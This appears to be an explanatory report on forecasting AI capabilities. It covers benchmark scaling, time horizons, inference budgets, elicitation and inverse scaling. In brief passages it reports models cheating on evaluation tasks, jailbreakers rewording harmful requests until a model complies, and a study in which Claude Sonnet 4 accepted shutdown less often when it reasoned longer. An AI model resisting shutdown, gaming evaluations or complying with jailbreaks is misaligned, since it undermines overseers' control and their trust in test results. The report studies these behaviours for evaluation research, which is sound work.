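The aim was to use small models to predict which text mixtures would produce the best 1-billion-parameter models. On three benchmarks, including MMLU, the new method did as well as a conventional curve fitted to the same probabilities using all the questions. On four others, including CommonsenseQA, it did better. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend. Truong and colleagues explain that the questions within each of these three are nearly all equally hard, so each additional answer adds little information.

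They also estimated ability from easy questions alone and used it to predict results on harder ones. Ability measured on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, predicted the scaling curve on ARC Challenge, its harder companion. Evaluators would like to do the same with dangerous abilities, but they would first need to know how difficult the hard questions are, and they can estimate that only from the results of models that have already attempted them. If every model so far has failed a task, evaluators can tell only that its difficulty is above those models' abilities. Truong and colleagues accept that their method suits established benchmarks, and they warn that difficulties measured under one test set-up may not hold under another.

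### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index treats each benchmark as a question with its own difficulty and slope, and gives each model a single ability. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but Epoch can compare them through overlapping results. If models A and B were both tested on an old benchmark, and B and C on a newer one, Epoch can compare A with C. Tracking trends over long periods depends on these links, because the benchmarks that separated models in 2023 are too easy for the best models now.

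The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on this index sped up once and has been steady since.

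The speed-up is hard to interpret because the points have no natural unit, and nobody can say which tasks a 15-point gain brings without going back to the benchmarks. The even spacing of the points also comes from the assumed S-curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which could make the speed-up look larger or smaller. A single number also cannot show a model's strengths and weaknesses. A new model that was much better than the last one at finding flaws in software, but slightly worse at everything else, could have the same index.

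### Difficulty in human time

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a scale with a more intuitive unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits an S-curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is close to item response theory, except that a stopwatch supplies the difficulty of each task:

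P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon and a = 0.6 would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can reliably complete two-hour tasks. The harness also affects these figures.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. The rate of growth depends heavily on where the trend line starts:

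| Start of the trend line | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A year of growth from 320 minutes would give about 19 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 92 hours at the fastest. The longer period includes more models, but most of them came before developers began training models to reason at length. The rate from the shorter period reflects current methods but rests on fewer models, so a couple of unusual ones could shift it. Errors in single measurements matter less. When METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026, recent horizons fell by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at the fastest rate.

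New models should have shown which rate was right, but the task set has too few long tasks to measure them reliably. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its success would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, so a small change in the assumed curve can greatly change the estimate. Models that cheat on the tasks make the figures even harder to interpret. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

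The AI Security Institute has tracked a similar trend in hacking. It reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models had exceeded the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. It also calculated that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months, close to METR's own figure for the period since 2023. Epoch's index rose at its usual pace over the same months, so a forecast of hacking ability based on general ability alone would probably have been too low. Such an underestimate can leave defenders too little time to prepare.

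### Is general ability just another name for size?

All these scales depend on the assumption that their numbers correspond to something real. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) doubts that the usual factors do. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Wrong answer keys or questions leaked into the training data can lower a benchmark's construct validity. Combining many benchmarks ought to average out such faults, but Kearns argues that it creates a different problem.

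Kearns argues that the main factor researchers extract from benchmark data largely reflects the number of parameters in a model. Age would have a similar effect if children aged five to fifteen were tested on reading, arithmetic and running. A single factor would explain most of the differences between them, because older children do better at all three. That factor would predict a child's running speed fairly well, but it would mostly reflect age rather than an ability that reading and running share.

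Kearns argues that factor models borrowed from psychology leave out a language model's size, which has no counterpart in human testing. Observational scaling laws include size but ignore measurement error, so their factors overfit the benchmarks used. Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model in which size influences a set of abilities and those abilities influence benchmark scores, with room for error in each score. When fitted to Open LLM Leaderboard results, it removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

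*Prescriptive Scaling* independently supports part of this. It also found that three factors explain about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the largest rose clearly with training compute. The share that one factor explains also depends on which models are in the sample. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models ranged from very weak to strong. The few models at the frontier are closer together in general ability, so among them the same factor would explain less of the variation and differences in particular skills would explain more.

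Defenders of a common scale can reply that a forecaster wants a number that rises as models are scaled up, and that it need not match any human idea of intelligence. They can also point out that Ruan and colleagues' factors predicted held-out scores better than either compute or parameter count, which a mere stand-in for size could not do. This is strong evidence that the factors capture more than size, but weaker evidence that they measure ability, because they are derived from the target model's own scores. If a developer trained a model on leaked test questions, the model would move up the scale, and Ruan and colleagues say that their method does not account for this.

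Both sides could be right about different uses. Whatever it represents, a general factor is useful for deciding which models need closer testing or for estimating an ordinary benchmark score. It is much less suitable for declaring a model safe, since a developer can train a particular skill well beyond the level the model's general ability would suggest. An evaluator could look for such cases by predicting each new model's hacking score from its other results and investigating any model that scores far higher than predicted.

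## How do results change with inference compute, tools and further training?

A model's measured ability depends partly on how much computation the tester lets it use. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *More compute, more capability* that the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

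Repeated attempts, longer working time, better tools and further training can each raise a score, and each can be scaled separately. A score therefore reflects the combination of model, budget and harness.

### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts have the simplest mathematics. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success is therefore:

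1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

Repeated attempts improve results more slowly on a whole benchmark than on a single task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models try mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, one open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Coverage roughly followed a power law, which seems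 to contradict the exponential improvement on each task.

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the difference to some tasks being harder than others. If a benchmark's tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing all k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Failure on one task with p = 0.5 | Average failure on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
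| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

After 100 attempts, the model has solved nearly every task on which its success rate per attempt is above about 1%. About one task in a hundred in this benchmark is harder than that. After 1,000 attempts, only tasks with a success rate below about 0.1% remain, and there are a tenth as many of those.

In general, failures after k attempts fall as k^(−b) if the number of tasks with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a power law in the average implies such a tail of very hard tasks. In the table, b is 1. A benchmark with more very hard tasks has a smaller b. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the failures.

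The same power law holds for attackers who keep rewording a harmful request until a model complies. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its resistance fell faster than any power law. Attackers succeeded on every prompt within their budget, so there was no tail of hard prompts to slow them down.

This explanation also lets evaluators forecast the curve of average success with less compute. They can estimate how single-attempt success rates are distributed and calculate the curve from that, instead of extending the curve directly. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this reduced the relative error in b by about a factor of ten. But the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution below the lowest rate a tester can measure, because a tester who sees 1,000 failures can't tell a task with a one-in-a-million success rate from an impossible one.

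Coverage is also a useful measure only when somebody can recognise the correct attempt. On the MATH problems, Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer, by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Coverage is a good measure of the threat from a hacker, who knows when an attack has worked, but it would greatly overstate the same model's usefulness to a student with no answer key.

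### Larger budgets

An agent can also spend more computation on one attempt by testing its work and correcting mistakes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this at AISI with three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they told the models whether each submission was correct.

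The table gives the average gain over results at the budget that published evaluations usually allow. The last column gives that gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
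| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's gain per doubling of the budget is close to FrontierMath's. Its total gain looks small because its budget grew by only 37%. The starting budget matters as much as the size of the increase. In its July summary, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This agrees with the table, because most of that gain comes before the budget reaches its usual level. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

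McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps most when the task lets the model use it, for example to run code or check a result. How the runs ended supports this. Without feedback, 94% of the FrontierMath runs stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 6% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, where a model can keep trying things on a computer, 34% ran out of tokens. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model has stopped finding new answers under that set-up, and a different harness might help it find more.

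Hacking tasks benefit especially from large token budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the total cost depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeated runs.

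Defensive security work may benefit less from extra inference spending than offensive work does. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on a benchmark of defensive tasks with spending limits of $2.10 and $4.20 per task. The higher limit added 0.9 points, with an uncertainty interval from −4.9 to +6.9. On Cybench, a set of offensive challenges, success rose with spending. If further studies confirm this difference, cheaper computation would help attackers more than defenders, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain for defence.

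### One long run or several short ones?

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long run or divide them among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs of a tenth the length, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
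| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

These success rates use the largest budget tested on each benchmark, and success on HealthBench means scoring above the median. Short runs did best where the model only had to answer a question. On the other three benchmarks, a run needs many tokens before it makes progress, so splitting the budget into shorter runs helped only near the largest budgets. The newest models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long run.

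*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found less favourable results on open-ended tasks, where the goal is the best possible solution. Agents improved quickly at first, then slowed until a long run did worse than independent attempts with the same number of tokens. Human contestants kept improving. One likely reason for the difference is that a pass-or-fail task ends when the model succeeds, while an agent on an open-ended task can keep refining a poor approach.

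Results also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure is inflated, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can identify the correct submission, but users of a medical or scientific assistant have no such check.

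### Progress during long projects

For tasks with no pass mark, a tester wants to know how quickly a model improves its work over many hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten model versions on 71 research and engineering tasks from two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench. The tasks include speeding up code for graphics processors and proving theorems in formal mathematics. A run's score at any moment is its best verified result up to then, so it can't fall.

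The researchers divided the tasks into ten categories, each with results from four or five models, and described the average score q in a category with this curve:

q / (1 − q) = e^A × (t/t₀)^κ

Here t is the time spent and t₀ is the time of the first measurement. The parameter A determines the starting score, and κ determines how fast the score grows. Doubling t multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by 2^κ. A model with a score of 30% and κ = 0.5 would reach 38% after one doubling and 46% after two.

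Zheng and colleagues estimated A and κ from five factors extracted from the models' scores on 29 ordinary benchmarks, much as observational scaling laws do. The factors have different weights in the two quantities, so models can start at the same level and then diverge, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in formal mathematics.

They fitted the curves to the first 60% of the budget on AutoLab and the first eight of twelve hours on EdgeBench, then predicted the rest. The typical error was 2.31 points, not much lower than the 3.10 points from assuming no further progress. The forecasts also covered less than one doubling of time, whereas AISI's two budgets for hacking tasks differ by a factor of 20.

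Between the first and last intervals, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models that made any progress on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%. Zheng and colleagues used this pattern to design a rule that stops a run when further gains no longer seem worthwhile. In a replay of past runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lost 2.4% of the score on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. They have not yet released the individual AutoLab runs, so nobody else can reproduce those results.

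Such a rule would save evaluators money on ordinary benchmarks, but it could do harm on tests for dangerous abilities, where a success after hours of apparent stagnation may be the most important result. The small average loss does not measure how often the rule would cut off such a run.

### Further training

Inference compute already has a unit, and Davidson and colleagues proposed a common one for prompts, tools and fine-tuning in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does. For example, if fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and the same kind of model would need five times the training compute to score 50% without fine-tuning, the gain is five.

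Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

A compute-equivalent gain applies to one task and one kind of model, because it depends on how steeply the score rises with training compute. If a new prompt adds four points on a task where ten times the training compute adds 20, the prompt is equivalent to using 1.6 times the training compute. If ten times the compute adds only two points, the same prompt is equivalent to using 100 times the compute, mainly because extra training compute raises the score so little. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that no amount of training would make possible without a tool, such as looking up today's news.

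Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the further training of reasoning models. The model attempts problems, an automatic checker or another model rewards good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Khatri and colleagues studied how its results scale in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours). They described the success rate R after an amount of computation C with an S-curve:

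R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before this training and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Unlike the power law for loss, this curve levels off at a ceiling that depends on the training recipe. The table compares two invented recipes that both start at 30%, with B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while recipe Y has a ceiling of 65% and takes 5,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

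| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 62% |

Khatri and colleagues found that training recipes differ in their performance ceilings, while many details of the method mostly affect how quickly a model approaches its ceiling. A developer who compared two of the recipes after 1,000 hours would pick the worse one. The researchers also fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with their recommended recipe, and it closely predicted the run's performance at 100,000.

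That is good evidence that a developer with a stable recipe can forecast this stage of training too. But the forecast was for new problems of the same kind as those used in training, so it gives little evidence about whether a model trained on mathematics will also get better at hacking. Outside evaluators can usually only measure the model before and after this stage, and only if the developer provides both versions.

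### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context.

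Astra's 62.7% can be compared with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored in July. The gap of 32.5 points is the best available estimate of Astra's lead under common conditions. With a harness its developer built for it, Astra scored 99.9%, which is 37.2 points higher than its other score. For Astra, changing the harness therefore made more difference than the change of model did. The 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra's users may be able to do.

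Comparing 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% would confuse the two effects. Results from the common harness also don't show which model would do better if each had the best possible software, because that harness may suit one developer's model better than another's.

The effects of harness and budget also depend on each other. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, for example 200,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let models use millions of tokens by having the harness replace older parts of the record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without a feature like this, most of a large budget would be useless, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model does not benefit from more computation.

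### Do stronger models gain more?

Open Philanthropy asked in its 2025 call how the returns to each enhancement vary with a model's size and architecture. Brown and colleagues partly answered this for repeated attempts. They plotted coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, and found that models from one family have curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. Within a family, a larger model acts like a smaller one given a fixed multiple of the attempts. Small models often show the largest gains because they start lower on the curve. Gemma 2B, for example, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. All eight Pythia models solved none of the same problems, perhaps because they had seen less code in training.

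The evidence on longer runs compares model generations, because developers do not publish the sizes of their strongest models. McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between generations into reach (which tasks a model can solve at all), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed, reliability on five and efficiency on four. Newer models gained less from extra parallel attempts, probably because they more often succeeded on the first.

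Testing every model with the same small token budget understates how fast models are improving. AISI found that the trend in hacking ability among models from the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models make the most progress on those tasks.

It is still unclear how large a token budget would be enough. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, and gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These figures rise more steeply than the power law AISI reports, which has an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so they are a doubtful basis for setting a budget. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

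Nobody has published a comparable set of curves for prompts, tools and fine-tuning across model sizes, so the call's question is still mostly open for those enhancements.

### How to report elicitation effort

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried to raise it. In an October 2025 post on reading the records of agents' runs, AISI observed that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would add.

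AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) summarises a checklist for its researchers. They first establish a baseline, to show how much an enhancement adds, and run a pilot study. They develop the enhancement without using test material, since a prompt tuned on the test questions would inflate the score. They look for gross failures, such as an agent that misuses its tools, and try a range of prompting methods before accepting a low result. They also record what did not work. These records are valuable for a science of scaling, because a curve of performance against elicitation effort would be too steep if it included only the successes.

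The protocol also links elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to compute. If a team of specialists took two months to get a result, that result is weak evidence of what an amateur could do in a weekend, but good evidence of what a hostile state could do. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute plans to estimate the resources and expertise that different actors would need to match its results.

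Human effort still has no agreed unit. In one approach from the same agenda, teams of cyber and AI experts work with a model and try to find the least human help it needs to complete a task. A fall in that amount from one model generation to the next is informative even if every model still fails without help. The result depends on how good the experts are.

A report on machine effort needs to give both tokens and cost. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the two relate differently to accuracy, so ranking agents by tokens may give a different order from ranking them by cost. METR (2026) says that a single score is adequate when more spending hardly changes it, but that a measure that includes spending is necessary when the returns are high. A tester has to try at least two budgets to find out which case applies.

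### When to test a released model again

Another question in the 2025 call is what should trigger a new test of a released model. There is no established rule, but the evidence on budgets suggests one trigger that evaluators could calculate in advance.

AISI describes a case in which a model succeeds on 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and on 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, each adding an average of 5.4 percentage points. A developer might have promised stronger safeguards at 40%, which the model would reach with about 180 million tokens if the trend continued. If the price of tokens fell by a factor of 3.6, someone who can now afford 50 million could reach that threshold with the same money. The evaluators could state that price in their original report and test again when tokens reach it, or pay for the larger budget at the start.

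Extrapolating results to larger budgets works only if the curve was still rising when the test ended and keeps its shape beyond that point. AISI is developing methods to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. It also wants to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks.

New harnesses are harder to anticipate than price changes, because their quality does not change as smoothly. Evaluators could keep a small set of tasks of graded difficulty and, whenever a much better harness appears, use it to run the old model on them. If the score rose by more than the gap between the model's original score and the threshold, that would justify repeating the full test. A model far below the threshold would need few repeats, while one just below it might need a new test after every notable release of tools.

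Further training is the most difficult case. A developer that keeps control of its model knows when the model has changed and can test the new version. Once the parameters are public, anyone can fine-tune them without telling an evaluator, and an attacker has good reason to keep it secret. For such models, evaluators would have to do their own fine-tuning before release and repeat their tests on a schedule, since they may never learn that someone has modified the model.

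## Which errors shrink with scale, and which persist or grow?

More training compute, longer reasoning and better tools raise most scores, but some errors stay about as common as models grow, and others become more common, a pattern called inverse scaling. Evaluators who find a fault in today's model need to know whether it is fading or growing. The next model may fix a fault that is already fading, but the developer has to change the training or add safeguards to address one that is growing.

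Google's PaLM models show four ways that error can change with scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM at four sizes on tasks from a contest to find cases where larger models do worse. The table gives accuracy by number of parameters.

| Errors as models grow | Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |
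| Stay flat | Redefine, with one solved example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Rise | Redefine, with no example | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Rise, then fall | Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |

In Repetitive Algebra, the model solves a simple equation after seeing a series of solved ones that nearly all have the same answer. In Redefine, a familiar symbol gets a new meaning, such as π being set to 462, and the model has to give the symbol's first digit. In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet, after seeing examples in which every sensible bet happened to win. Researchers call it U-shaped scaling when accuracy falls and then rises again as models get larger.

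A forecast based only on the two smallest models would have predicted that PaLM would fail Hindsight Neglect almost completely at 540 billion parameters. Redefine appears twice because adding a single solved example to the prompt turned a rising error into a flat one, so the shape of the error curve depends on the prompt as well as the task. It also depends on the smallest model, which for PaLM was trained on only 40 billion tokens, against 780 billion for the others. The first step in the table is therefore a roughly 150-fold increase in compute.

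### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest that produced these tasks. The organizers asked the public for tasks on which larger language models do worse, received 99 entries over two rounds and gave prizes to 11. They tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to catch tasks that exploited the quirks of one model family. Crowd workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of a sample from each winning task, so wrong answer keys do not explain the trends.

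McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. On four of the tasks, including Redefine, larger models seem to rely more on what they memorised in training and less on the prompt. A large model asked for a quotation that ends in "heavy" still completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder". Another four tasks each contain an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. A model that has learned a beagle is a dog but overlooks the word "not" will answer "dog" when asked what a beagle is not. A weaker model that cannot handle the format does better by guessing.

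In Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, the solved examples are correct but misleading, and only larger models are good enough at spotting patterns to be misled. The remaining task, Modus Tollens, may show models imitating human mistakes. In one example, the premises are that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. The model is asked whether it follows that he doesn't have a pet. The conclusion is valid, but people often get such arguments wrong, and models learn from what people write. However, the correct answer to every question in this task is "yes", so a small model can get full marks by always answering "yes". PaLM scored 100% at 1 billion parameters and 0% at 8 billion, which looks more like a change in the model's default answer than the loss of a skill.

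The organisers awarded no first or second prize, partly because many of the tasks did not demonstrate serious consequences in real use. Some of the earlier cases they collected come closer to doing so. One study found that a language model ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of its training data, which can include personal information. Another tested Codex, OpenAI's programming model, on prompts containing subtle bugs. Larger versions wrote more correct code, but the gap between their results on buggy and clean prompts was wider. That gap is close to what Steinhardt called intent misalignment. A tester who counted only correct programs would have seen steady improvement.

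### Trends that reversed

The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. When it was included, performance on six of the eleven tasks fell and then recovered as models grew, one task improved throughout, and only four still got worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier but wrong task, and that large models learn to ignore it.

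Some recoveries were small. On the task about sayings, PaLM's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 31.0% and recovered only to 40.2%. GPT-4 later scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the sayings task.

Changing the prompt often helped more than scaling did. In a task called Into the Unknown, the model must choose which of two facts would help answer a question. The largest PaLM model scored 36.7% with the original prompt, 47.9% with one solved example and 83.4% when the example also included the reasoning. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, which may have removed some of these failures in ordinary use.

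Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse. Their share ranges from 3.9% of the problems on a science and mathematics benchmark to 11.3% on BoolQ. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored between 48% and 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored between 41% and 54%. The reported effect is very large, but part of it comes from selection. Any big set of questions will contain some on which small models happen to do better, and looking only at those exaggerates the difference. Collecting new answers to the same 115 problems would show how much of the effect is real.

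### When longer reasoning hurts

More inference compute can lower accuracy, just as greater model size can. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, first tested reasoning models on the contest's tasks and found that accuracy hardly fell as the models reasoned for longer. They then built new tasks on which longer reasoning did lower accuracy.

In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and is asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly nearly every time without extended reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

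The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The first was to ask a model for more or less reasoning. The second was to let the model choose, then compare its shortest and longest answers to the same question. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's score on the fruit task fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning lengthened under the second method, but showed no such fall under the first. The second method can make length look more harmful than it is, because confusion may cause a model to reason for longer. The first is better evidence of what happens when a user raises the reasoning budget.

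Models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored distracting statements but made mistakes when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox. It did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few real students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

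Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being shut down. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed. This was the clearest trend among 15 safety-related tasks, most of which gave flat or noisy results, so it may be partly due to chance. The questions measure what a model says about shutdown, which may differ from what it would do. Still, a safety test at one reasoning length can miss a tendency that appears at another, and running the same questions at several lengths takes few extra resources.

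### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two models with the same error rate can fail in different ways. One may give the same wrong answer every time, while the other gives a different one on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The version below uses the Brier score (squared differences summed over the answer options), so a run scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. The table shows three invented models that each answer one four-choice question ten times.

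| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 6 the same wrong option | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 4 right, 2 for each wrong option | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the top row, the average answer gives 0.4 to the correct option and 0.6 to one wrong option. The squared bias is therefore (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the remaining 0.48 is variance. A majority vote over the ten runs would give the wrong answer in the top row and the right one in the middle row, although both models are right equally often. The bottom row shows that high incoherence is not always bad, because a model that is nearly always right on a question can also have it when its few errors are scattered across runs.

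Hägele and colleagues measured this on science and general-knowledge questions, software faults and questions about safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family, and most questions had at least 30 answers from each model. Incoherence changed differently with reasoning length, difficulty and size:

| What increases | What happened to incoherence |
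|---|---|
| Reasoning or number of actions, as chosen by the model | Rose on every type of task |
| Reasoning budget, as set by the tester | Fell slightly for most models |
| Model size, easy questions | Fell |
| Model size, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |

Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be hard, but difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the top row, because the same pattern held within single questions. When the researchers split a model's answers to each question into shorter and longer halves, the longer half was more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Larger budgets had the opposite effect, so length itself is probably not the cause. Long reasoning may instead be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

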